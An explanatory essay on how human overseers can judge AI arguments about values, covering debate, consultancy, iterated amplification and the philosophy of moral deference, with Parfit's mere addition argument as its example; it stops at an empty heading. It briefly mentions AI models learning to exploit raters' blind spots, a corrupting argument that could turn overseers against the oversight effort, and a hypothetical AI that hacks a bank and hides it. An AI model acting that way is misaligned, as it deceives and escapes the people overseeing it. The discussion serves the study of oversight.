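# Teaching human overseers to follow AI arguments about values, or asking less of them

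## What can overseers do when an AI reasons better than they do?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people judge what AI systems produce or propose to do, and their judgement decides whether a developer rewards the output in training, a user accepts it, or an organisation acts on it. The overseer may be one person or a group. Oversight works while the overseer can tell good output from bad, and becomes harder when an AI can reason through problems that its overseer cannot check. The difference between the AI's ability and the overseer's is the competence gap.

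The gap in reasoning ability is especially awkward for value arguments, which are arguments for conclusions about what is good, right or worth pursuing. Overseers can check a mathematical proof with a proof-checking program, and they can wait to see whether a forecast comes true, but no comparable test settles an argument about what is good. One response is to use AI to teach and assist overseers until they can evaluate such arguments themselves. Another is to accept that they will not follow the arguments and ask them to do something easier.

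### What an overseer does

AI models learn from their overseers' judgements during training. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the basic loop: a model does a task, people say which outputs they prefer, and developers use those preferences to adjust the model. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage, from the choice of training data to the audit of the finished system. Even where AI does most of the grading, people choose the principles it grades by, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Errors in that judgement spread to the model. If raters consistently prefer answers that merely look good, the model will learn to produce such answers.

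Once a system is deployed, overseers decide about particular cases. Often this is one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. AI agents carry out long chains of actions, and nobody can approve every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends combining points where the agent must stop and wait for a person with live monitoring, batch review, and AI-assisted oversight.

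Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system, and stay alert to their own tendency to defer to it. An amendment has postponed these obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Human judgement is slow and AI raters are cheap, but developers still use human judgement as the standard, mainly because they want the model to learn human goals and values, and people are the only source of evidence about those. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human values as hidden from direct observation, dependent on context, different across cultures and liable to change. Human ratings are therefore sometimes misleading evidence of what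 people value. Replacing the raters with another AI does not remove the problem, since someone still has to judge whether that AI rates well.

### Too long to check, or too hard to follow

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by whether people can demonstrate them or judge the results. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can judge the result. Computer scientists draw a similar line between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose answers it can check quickly. On still harder tasks, people cannot judge an answer even when it comes with an explanation, because the flaw in it is too subtle. For example, a spectator cannot rate a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human,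 without being roughly as strong as the program.

A person may fail to judge an answer for two quite different reasons, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The obstacle may be a shortage of reviewers' time. A company's coding agents might submit 400 changes a day, each of which a competent engineer could understand in three hours. Full review would take 150 engineers working eight-hour days. If the company has 15, each change gets 18 minutes. These reviewers could understand any single change given enough time, so they need a way to catch more errors in 18 minutes.

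The overseer may also be unable to follow the argument, however much time they have. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that AI-written solutions to safety problems will come to rely on such arguments, in which people could not find the errors at all. An argument about values might weigh thousands of interacting considerations, and no person could hold enough of them in mind to tell whether the weighing was fair.

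The term "scalable oversight" can suggest two different problems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs, which seems to be about ability. But "scalable" can also suggest covering a large number of outputs, so the Google DeepMind researchers Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

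Overseers need different remedies when an argument takes too much time or money to check than when they can't follow it. Hiring reviewers, checking a random sample and writing shorter summaries all save time, but they don't help a person who can't recognize a flaw even when looking straight at it. The line between the two problems is not sharp. If checking one action would use up a project's whole budget, it makes little difference whether someone could eventually have understood it. And if one person can't follow an argument today, a team of specialists might, or the same person might after a year of study. For AI systems that reason only somewhat better than people but produce far more, a shortage of time or money for checking is probably the more common problem.

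Value arguments pose a further difficulty that more time or more talented overseers would not remove. Bowkis and colleagues contrast crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement of others is systematically flawed. In those cases, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct. It becomes weaker as training continues, because a model trained on approval keeps the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

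### From full understanding to a bare verdict

The two responses are best seen as the ends of a range. At one end, an AI explains, answers questions and sets exercises until the overseer understands the argument. An overseer who understands it grasps why the conclusion holds, and can show this by answering questions the explanation did not cover. At the other end, in thin oversight, people judge verdicts, summaries or narrow questions without following the argument. For example, a minister practises thin oversight by approving a dam after reading "the dam is safe" on the cover of an engineering report and asking who signed it.

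Most proposals fall in between. Jain and colleagues study two. In rater assistance, a person makes the judgement with help from an AI, which may supply anything from raw search results to a finished verdict with reasons; the more it supplies, the less the person has to work out. In hybridization, the AI's rating is used where the AI is confident, and people rate the rest. Zhang and colleagues propose a third, in which the AI makes a claim and the person asks for details small enough to check, then accepts the claim once enough checks have passed. Their example is a conference organiser who tests the claim that a schedule has no clashes by checking randomly chosen speaker and room requirements, without reading the whole schedule. Amplification, which gives overseers AI assistants that each handle part of a question, also falls in between.

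So do two procedures that many of the experiments use.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The proposal, by Irving and colleagues, relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a judge who would never have found a flaw may recognise it once an opponent points it out.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and responds to the judge's questions. Researchers have used it mainly as a comparison for debate since *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

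Studies set different rules for debate and consultancy, which affects how the two compare. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran one version in which the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer and another in which it chose its own. They also had judges answer without AI help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let participants take their own positions, so a proposer defends its own solution and a critic may agree or disagree. They argue that a consultant told to defend an answer it would not have given is an artificially weak adviser, which makes it too easy for debate to do better.

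All this is still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production.

### Four things an explanation can change

Wherever a method falls on this range, it usually involves an AI explaining something to a person. It is tempting to ask simply whether the explanation helped. But an explanation can change four things, and they need not move together:

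- accuracy, how often the overseer's judgement is correct;
- confidence, how sure the overseer feels;
- acceptance, how often the overseer goes along with the AI;
- understanding, in the sense above.

In a hypothetical experiment, an overseer judges 100 answers from an AI, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. The overseer then judges another 100, equally hard and with the same mix, this time with the AI's explanations. After each batch, the overseer takes a transfer test, answering 20 new questions on the same subject without the AI.

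| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 50 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 | 24 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 68 | 74 |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Transfer test (of 20) | 9 | 9 |

Accuracy rose by six points, which would look like a success if nothing else were measured, but the overseer now catches only 6 wrong answers, down from 18. The score rose because the overseer accepted 92 answers instead of 62, and most of the AI's answers were right. Accepting everything unread would have scored 70. Calibration got worse, since confidence used to match accuracy closely and now exceeds it by 16 points. The transfer score did not change, so the overseer has learned to trust the AI without learning anything about the subject.

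This pattern is plausible. Shi and colleagues found that reviewers with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors even where their overall accuracy rose. The opposite can also happen. A reviewer who spends an afternoon learning how a kind of argument works might go from 9 to 15 on the transfer test, yet accept fewer answers than before and feel less sure of each one, because they have learned how many ways there are to be wrong.

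An explanation can be plausible without being very useful. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's explanation of its answer doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it. They want explanations whose content a person can check, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

Filling in the first three rows of the table also requires knowing which answers were right, which value arguments don't provide. Researchers therefore tend to work on questions where such ground truth exists. The AISI agenda assumes that the quality of outputs is knowable in principle, and the mathematical model in Zhang and colleagues covers only statements that are definitely true or false. For a contested claim about what is good, an experimenter can still measure confidence and acceptance, but accuracy is harder to measure.

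### A value argument to work with

The philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition argument, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose a number can represent how well a person's life goes, and that any life above zero is worth living.

World A contains 1,000 people at welfare 100. World A+ contains the same 1,000 people at 100 and another 1,000 at 50. World B contains 2,000 people, all at 80.

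1. A+ seems no worse than A. The original people are exactly as well off, and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. B seems better than A+. It is more equal, its total welfare is higher (160,000 against 150,000), and so is its average (80 against 75).
3. So B is better than A.

We can repeat the process by adding 2,000 people at welfare 40 to world B and then levelling everyone to 64. By the same reasoning, the result is better than B. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a fifth. After 10 rounds there are about a million people at welfare 10.7, and after 20 there are about a billion at 1.15, with lives barely worth living. The argument implies that this last world is better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought it unacceptable, but did not find a satisfactory theory that avoids it.

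Philosophers disagree about what to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out eight kinds of response. One is to judge populations by average welfare, which blocks step 1 because the average falls from 100 to 75. But this principle also ranks a single person at welfare 101 above any number of people at 100. Another is to say that a life adds value only above some critical level. If that level is 60, each extra person in A+ counts as minus 10, so A+ is worse than A. Critics ask how lives worth living can make a world worse, and point out that such views sometimes prefer adding a few tormented lives to adding many mildly good ones. Some philosophers deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, as step 3 requires, some hold that no quantity of small goods can outweigh the best things in life, and some accept the conclusion.

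An overseer can check every sum in this argument in a few minutes and still not know whether to believe it. It is easier to find out whether they have understood it. One way is to ask them what happens if everyone in B is at 70 instead of 80. The total is then 140,000 and the average 70, both lower than in A+, so equality is the only remaining reason to accept step 2. An overseer who understands the argument will notice this, whether or not they are inclined to accept the conclusion.

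## If the verdict is reliable, why does it matter whether the overseer understands it?

Suppose an AI with an excellent record tells an overseer that Parfit's world B is better than world A, and gives no reasons. Philosophers call a moral claim made without reasons pure moral testimony, and they disagree about whether an adult should ever simply believe one. Their arguments apply directly to thin oversight, where the AI gives a bare verdict on a question of value.

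The philosopher Alison Hills (2015) illustrates the puzzle in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* with a conversation about tax. Someone says that a 1% increase in sales tax would raise a certain number of millions for the government. If the speaker knows the subject, the listener should believe it. The speaker then says that increasing sales tax is morally wrong. Many people would want to hear why and make up their own minds, however good the speaker's credentials.

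### What a verdict leaves out

Hills's explanation, which first appeared in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that the listener wants moral understanding, and that this differs from knowing that the claim is true. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, spells out the difference as a set of abilities. Take the claim that giving to charity is good, and the reason that it helps people in great need. Someone understands why the claim is true if they accept both the claim and the reason and can, in suitable circumstances:

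1. follow another person's explanation of why the claim is true;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. draw the conclusion from the reason;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason;
5. give the right reason when told the conclusion;
6. give the right reason in a similar case when told the conclusion there.

A person could memorise an explanation and still fail on similar cases, such as one where the charity turns out to be very inefficient. Transfer tests check for this failure.

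Hills compares understanding to knowing how to swim or ride a bicycle, which people have to practise and rarely learn from being told. But the comparison counts against bare verdicts much more than against explanations. Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that students acquire scientific understanding partly from textbooks and lectures, and that "this is wrong because it is cruel" already gives a reason. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* likewise argues that some testimony can be a source of moral understanding. An AI that gives reasons, sets exercises and corrects the answers does what a teacher does, and Hills's account does not imply that it must fail.

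Hills holds that nobody can understand why a claim is true if the claim is false. This is awkward for oversight because philosophers disagree on whether world B is better than world A, so no examiner can certify that an overseer understands why it is better. The examiner can certify only that the overseer can work with the argument, which a person can do very ably even if the argument is unsound.

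Hills's six abilities may also leave something out. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that Hills's account gives too little weight to first-hand experience, and *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* argues that moral understanding has a second component. If Sliwa is right, an overseer taught by an AI could pass every test on, say, the ethics of end-of-life care and still lack something that nurses learn on the ward.

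### The case for taking someone's word

The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks the unease about pure moral deference needs explaining. If there are moral facts, as there are facts of geography, some people are presumably better placed to know them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than asking a geographer. In the talk *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) explains the unease by arguing that people who defer cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said to does the right thing, but not because it is fair.

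Sliwa thinks the unease comes from badly chosen examples. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. We are disturbed that Sam did not already know, but given that he didn't, phoning was the best thing he could do. In another, Eleanor stops thinking about whether eating meat is wrong and believes a friend who tells her that it is. This is troubling because thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about meat, so another equally reliable friend could have told her the opposite. Sliwa also describes people who ask for advice so that they will have someone to blame.

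Without those complications, deferring seems ordinary. Suppose a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They would gain if the answer were yes, and they know this may be biasing their judgement. Further reflection might only help them rationalise, so they do well to accept the friend's answer and stop deliberating.

Several other philosophers share this view. In *A plea for moral deference*, Sreenivasan rejects the consensus that something is wrong with deferring. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that understanding is better than mere knowledge but denies that this is a reason to disregard reliable testimony. According to McGrath, Timothy Williamson argued in 2025 that the unease about deferring reflects a local cultural taste for autonomy.

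The wedding case has a close parallel in AI oversight. A company's employees may be poor judges of whether their own product manipulates its users, and a disinterested adviser might well judge better. But Sliwa's defence of moral deference does not cover disputed questions. Sliwa compares Eleanor to the owner of a painting that some experts call a real Monet and others call a fake. The owner cannot settle the matter by picking an expert, and for the same reason Sliwa thinks nobody could justifiably become a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, on someone else's word. The mere addition argument is disputed in the same way. So the best-developed defence of moral deference does not justify an overseer in accepting an AI's verdict on it, unless the overseer has some special reason to think the AI has succeeded where able philosophers have not.

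Perhaps the AI's superior ability is a reason to defer to it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of moral deference to a general suspicion of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than oneself to find the answer. On that view, the suspicion should fade once the adviser is clearly better placed. But an overseer who can't follow the AI's arguments would need another way to tell that it is better placed.

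### How a novice can choose between experts

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman assumes that a shortage of time, money or ability keeps the layperson from becoming an expert before the decision is due, which is also the situation of a thin overseer. The layperson could look to five sources of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and their replies to each other;
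- whether other experts agree;
- what other experts think of the two, including their formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Laypeople can sometimes follow an argument well enough to accept its conclusion on its merits. When they cannot, Goldman suggests watching how the experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of treating quick, smooth replies as evidence, because good debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. Such replies from an AI are almost no evidence of expertise, since a language model can argue either side fluently and without delay. Unanswered objections remain informative if the overseer can tell whether a reply actually addresses the objection. In population ethics they seldom settle much, because every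 major position has awkward implications and a well-rehearsed reply to them.

Agreement is worth less than it appears when the experts are not independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. Their joint agreement should multiply the odds of H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

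Suppose one model endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the overseer initially gives H a probability of 50%, the model's endorsement raises that to 80%. If a second model with the same record also endorses H, and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability rises to 94%. But if the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time whether H is true or false, the right-hand fraction is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the probability stays at 80%, even after ten more such models endorse H. Different companies' models learn from much the same text, often by similar methods, so an overseer should not assume that their errors are independent.

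Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts believe. Credentials therefore have the same weakness as agreement. The closest thing an AI has to a credential is a test score, which is useful where the examiners know the answers. Hills observes that ethics has no accredited or universally recognised experts, so it is hard to say who would set an ethics test for an AI.

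Evidence of bias is more useful. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI has no salary, but its developer has commercial interests and may have trained it to win people's approval. Overseers can check for some biases without knowing the right answer. They can ask the AI the same moral question twice, saying once that the user is in favour and once that the user is against. If the verdict changes with the user's opinion, it is not a good guide to the right answer. This check will miss a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction.

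Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A layperson who sees many such predictions come true can conclude that astronomers know something, without learning any astronomy. This method suits AI systems unusually well because a developer can test one model on thousands of questions whose answers are already known, although the record may not carry over to the next version.

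Nobody can check an answer about values directly. McGrath has argued that the only way to check someone's answers to controversial moral questions is to do one's own moral reasoning. Sliwa replies that the same is true of perception and mathematics, where people trust each other anyway, and that someone without an independent check on others has none on themselves either. This is a good argument against automatically preferring one's own judgement, but it does not provide a record of independently checked answers. An overseer could reasonably trust an AI about bullying or fairness at work after seeing it judge many ordinary cases well, but that success is weak evidence that it can correctly compare a thousand excellent lives with a billion barely good ones. A value argument often has factual premises too, such as what a policy would do to wages, and the AI can earn a track record on those.

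### Does a reliable AI make understanding unnecessary?

Understanding might matter because it is valuable in itself, because it lets overseers catch errors, or because it lets them extend a conclusion to cases nobody asked about. If the AI is reliable, some of these reasons weaken much more than others.

The value of understanding for its own sake is the weakest of these reasons for requiring it of overseers. Hills presents moral understanding as an ideal, but accepts that people who fall short of it sometimes do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Sliwa finds it odd to worry about moral credit at all. If a weak swimmer calls a stronger one to rescue a child, hardly anyone cares whether the caller deserves full credit. An overseer's decisions mainly affect other people, and a patient waiting for a kidney has far more at stake in whether the allocation rule is right than in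 whether the official who approved it acted for the best reasons. Habitual deference might still weaken people's practical wisdom over time, though Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, argues that artificial moral agents need not have this effect.

There may be an exception for decisions about a person's life or liberty. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that respect for human dignity can require a moral agent to take responsibility for such a decision, so that leaving it to a machine would be an injustice even if human experts agreed with the result. This supports requiring the overseer to understand the decision only if taking responsibility for it involves being able to defend it. That seems plausible, because a judge who can defend a prison sentence only by saying that the software recommended it has not taken much responsibility for it.

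The need to catch errors is a stronger reason, though a reliable AI weakens it. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 980 are right. An overseer who follows the arguments catches 12 of the 20 errors but wrongly rejects 49 (5%) of the correct verdicts. If the overseer's decision is final, 57 outcomes are wrong instead of 20. If the AI had been right only 700 times, an overseer who caught errors and rejected correct verdicts at the same rates would have cut the errors from 300 to 155. Whether checking helps therefore depends on how reliable the AI is, which nobody has established for value arguments.

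An overseer has options besides overruling the AI or obeying it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI's output should be one reason among others, not a replacement for human judgement. Sliwa similarly argues that when a trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient's other evidence still counts. In the example with 980 correct verdicts, the overseer could send the 61 disputed verdicts for a second look.

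Understanding also affects how much evidence an overseer's approval gives everyone else. In Goldman's terms, someone who approves whatever the AI proposes, right or wrong, adds no evidence. In the opening section's hypothetical experiment, explanations raised the overseer's accuracy but made approval less informative, because the share of approved answers that were right fell from 81% to 74%. Goldman allows that a second expert does add evidence if they hear the first one's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and still agree. An overseer who understands an argument can do this, unless every objection they know came from the AI.

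Not every overseer has to understand every argument. Scientists often check a colleague's opinions against their own on questions they know well, and if the colleague proves reliable, they trust the colleague on other questions. Similarly, a few people could work through a sample of an AI's arguments about values and judge its reliability for the other overseers, as long as the remaining arguments resembled the sample.

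Extending a conclusion to new cases is the hardest of these jobs to hand over. Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a man named Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Peter is right to believe the women who tell him that someone is sexist, but he still cannot recognise the next case himself. If he always had an AI available, he could ask it each time, but he would have to notice that there was something to ask. The verdict that world B is better than A+ does not show that the answer might change if everyone in B were at 70 instead of 80, so an overseer who had only the verdict would have no reason to ask about that case.

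The AI could be told to point out such cases, but then the overseer relies on it to raise the questions as well as answer them. That may be acceptable for someone who decides one case at a time and can wait for a warning. It is riskier for people who turn a few verdicts into a rule or a training principle, because the rule will be applied to thousands of cases that none of them has looked at.

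## How is amplification meant to let a weaker overseer judge a stronger AI?

An overseer who cannot follow a whole argument may still be able to follow each of its parts. Amplification builds on this hope. A person divides a hard question among AI assistants, and the combined answer counts as the overseer's judgement. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known version, iterated amplification, for tasks such as designing a transit system, where no single person can do the work or judge the result.

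### The training loop

The loop involves a person, H, and a model, X.

1. H receives a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. X answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H uses these answers to write an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train X to predict the answer that H produced with X's help.
5. H moves on to new questions, with the improved X as assistant.

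At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns only to copy what H can do alone. Once X can answer simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them up, and X then learns to answer those too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person answering questions with access to a model M. In that notation, each round of training aims at

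Mₙ₊₁ ≈ Amp(Mₙ).

If M₀ is useless, M₁ imitates a person working alone, and M₂ imitates a person whose assistants are each as good as a person working alone. If each person asks their assistants three smaller questions, Mₙ imitates a group of (3ⁿ − 1)/2 people. That is 1 person for M₁, 4 for M₂, 13 for M₃, and 29,524 for M₁₀, after ten rounds.

To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and used it to generate X's training data. They tested the loop on five toy problems. In one, X had to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find the result of 20 shuffles, H asks for the result of 10, then asks where another 10 would take the item from there. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting, depending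 on the problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

In these tests, though, H was a short computer program. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems. OpenAI says the method assumes that a person given part of a task can identify its smaller components, and that a person can do the smallest pieces. In OpenAI's example, someone defending a computer network would consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces would be judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

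*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which is closely related to amplification. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and developers use its scores to train an AI agent. In the recursive version, people rate each new agent's work with help from agents trained in earlier rounds. The people evaluate answers instead of writing them, but they still depend on assistants for the parts they cannot check.

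### Nobody has to understand the whole answer

If the loop worked perfectly and ran forever, it would approach an ideal that Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, defines by a recursion:

HCH(Q) = H's answer to Q, when H may put questions to HCH.

The name is a recursive acronym of the post's title. A person consults copies of the same person, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano considered this the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, while granting that it had plenty of problems. One, raised by a commenter, is that many different patterns of answers may satisfy the definition. For example, if every copy passes the question on and repeats the answer it gets back, the definition is satisfied whether they all answer "yes" or all answer "no". A tree of consultations with finite depth avoids this because the people at the bottom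 have to answer unaided.

The system can become far more capable than anyone in it without any one person needing to understand the whole answer. In the ten-round example, the person at the top reads one question and three answers. So does everyone below, except the people at the bottom, who read one small question each. The trained model does not keep this tree of questions and answers. Christiano and colleagues expect it to reach its answers by some other procedure, so an overseer could not use the tree to retrace its reasoning afterwards.

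Amplification is therefore closer to thin oversight than its name suggests. Each person understands one piece, and the person at the top accepts a few verdicts from below. The overseer trusts the result because each step was judged by someone capable of judging it.

For questions of value, much depends on the people who combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for comparing two transit systems, with branches for usefulness, cost and risk. Many of its smaller questions are factual, such as how often trains would be late. But someone must decide how to weigh one group's shorter journeys against another's higher fares, and which risks are acceptable. The AI being trained, X, is meant to learn these value judgements from how the human overseer, H, combines the answers. The quality of those judgements will depend partly on how much H gets to see.

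### How much should each person see?

A tree of 29,524 people who each err once in a thousand times will contain about 30 mistakes. Asking several copies of a person the same question can fix occasional lapses. But in *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano worries about a message that would corrupt anyone who read it. A clever argument might convince a person to sabotage the whole effort, and repetition would not help because the same argument would convince every copy of that person.

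Amplification can use either of two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much of the question and the answers as time allows, perhaps for a whole day. A low-bandwidth overseer reads only short messages from a limited set and passes everything else along unread.

Christiano's case for low bandwidth starts by measuring how complex a question is:

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person inventing questions at random would come up with Q. Suppose the simplest corrupting message has complexity k_A, and people can split every question into pieces simpler than that. Then nobody in the tree ever reads anything complex enough to corrupt them. Christiano felt fairly safe if overseers could receive any of 10⁸ possible messages and quite unsafe at 10³⁰. For comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of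 seven or eight words. The lower figure has the advantage that people could test it. Ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and if they deliberately looked for attacks, Christiano expected them to find these at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance.

The drawback is that fragments lack context. Christiano credits the clearest example to Wei Dai, a longstanding critic of the proposal. A bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and can use that skill only on whole sentences. If no one is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and eventually the system can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and calls the result an "impoverished overseer". The hope is that enough of these overseers working together could recover the lost skills from outside sources.

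In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argues that the loss would also affect the skills oversight depends on. A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. To split up a request helpfully, a person has to sense what the user meant and what the user would object to, and much of that knowledge is as hard to put into words as a translator's. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into a bank without knowing that this is against the user's morals.

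Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence that a good system could probably avoid. The AI would become incorrigible if, say, it hid the theft because it expected the user to correct it. Dai later noted that the post had used "corrigible" differently from Christiano. Christiano did agree that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors in its understanding of the user. That ability would have to grow as the system did.

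Dai also asked why anyone would use people at all if they would act as "human transistors" carrying out tiny mechanical steps, since programmers could write those steps as an algorithm. Christiano answered that amplification can turn an algorithm that works but is hopelessly slow into a competitive one, and that a person reading even short messages can do much more than hand-written code.

Dai and Christiano partly agreed about values. Dai feared that the system would improvise a poor way of learning what users value, and would lack whatever allows people to improve their philosophical methods. Christiano said that it could admit ignorance or hand such questions to some other process, and that moral progress might then slow relative to other kinds of progress. Dai objected that the system would first have to recognise its ignorance. Christiano agreed that this might be hard, but did not expect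 a simple error such as constant overconfidence.

That is a reasonable defence of amplification as a way to build a cooperative assistant. But it doesn't much help an overseer who has to judge a value argument, because by Christiano's account the system might decline to answer.

### The mere addition argument as a tree

Parfit's argument from the opening section shows where the difficulty arises. Someone deciding whether to accept the Repugnant Conclusion could split the problem into four questions, each small enough to answer directly.

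| Leaf question | Natural answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Does adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, make a world worse? | No |
| 2. If a change makes everyone equal and raises both total and average welfare, is the result better? | Yes |
| 3. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, is the first better than the third? | Yes |
| 4. Could a billion people at welfare 1.15 make a better world than 1,000 people at 100? | No |

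Most people could answer each of these in a minute and could split some further. The University of Maryland lecture notes *How many people should there be?* give a historical version of the first. A+ is the world before Europeans reached America, with people on both continents, and A is the same world if nobody had crossed into America. Few would say that the first Americans made the world worse. Notes from Pomona College (2021) split the second leaf by adding a world called Divided B, in which the two groups stay separate but have equal welfare. A reviewer first compares A+ with Divided B, then confirms that B is the same as Divided B.

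The four natural answers cannot all be right. Twenty rounds of the first three lead from world A to the world in the fourth.

The people who answered the leaves have no way of knowing this. Since at least one answer is wrong, the probabilities that the four are right can add up to at most 3, an average of 75% each. But if each of the four reviewers is 90% sure, their probabilities add up to 3.6. No one could find a mistake by looking at any single leaf alone.

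The person at the top receives "no, yes, yes, no" and has to decide which answer to give up. Adding a fifth leaf for this decision would not help, because nobody can answer it without considering the other four and their consequences. Assistants could still help by listing the drawbacks of each option, such as the objections to critical-level views, but the person at the top would still have to choose between the options, which is the problem the tree was supposed to solve.

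This argument is short enough that a high-bandwidth overseer could read all four leaves and the costs on one page. A much longer argument would not fit on a page, and in a low-bandwidth system no one would see the whole page, even for this short argument.

Splitting can also hide a gap between two steps. The first leaf establishes that A+ is no worse than A, but the conclusion that B is better than A requires A+ to be at least as good as A. That is a stronger claim if some worlds cannot be ranked against each other. A reviewer who sees only the first leaf would probably treat "no worse than" and "at least as good as" as equivalent, and a reviewer who sees only the third leaf would not know which phrase the first had used.

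Keeping the leaves apart has some merit, because a reviewer who knows where the argument is heading might call A+ worse just to escape the conclusion. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, quotes Parfit's view that to avoid the paradox we must judge A+ "without considering the rest of the argument". But many philosophers think it is proper to reconsider a principle after seeing what it implies. Whoever designs the tree settles this disagreement, possibly without noticing, by choosing what to show each reviewer.

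Building the tree around A+ also assumes an answer to the third leaf before anyone reads it. Larry Temkin, in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, questioned whether "better than" carries over in this way. What matters when we compare A with A+ may differ from what matters when we compare A with B. If so, comparing A with B by way of A+ changes the question.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that current protocols in AI safety research assume one person can judge every small question clearly and correctly, although experts will still disagree on some of them. Splitting a question still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but it is unknown how often they are. Uncertain answers are also hard to combine. If reviewers rightly give each of three premises a 90% probability, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how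 the premises are related, and someone who reviews only one premise cannot narrow that range.

### What happened when people tried it

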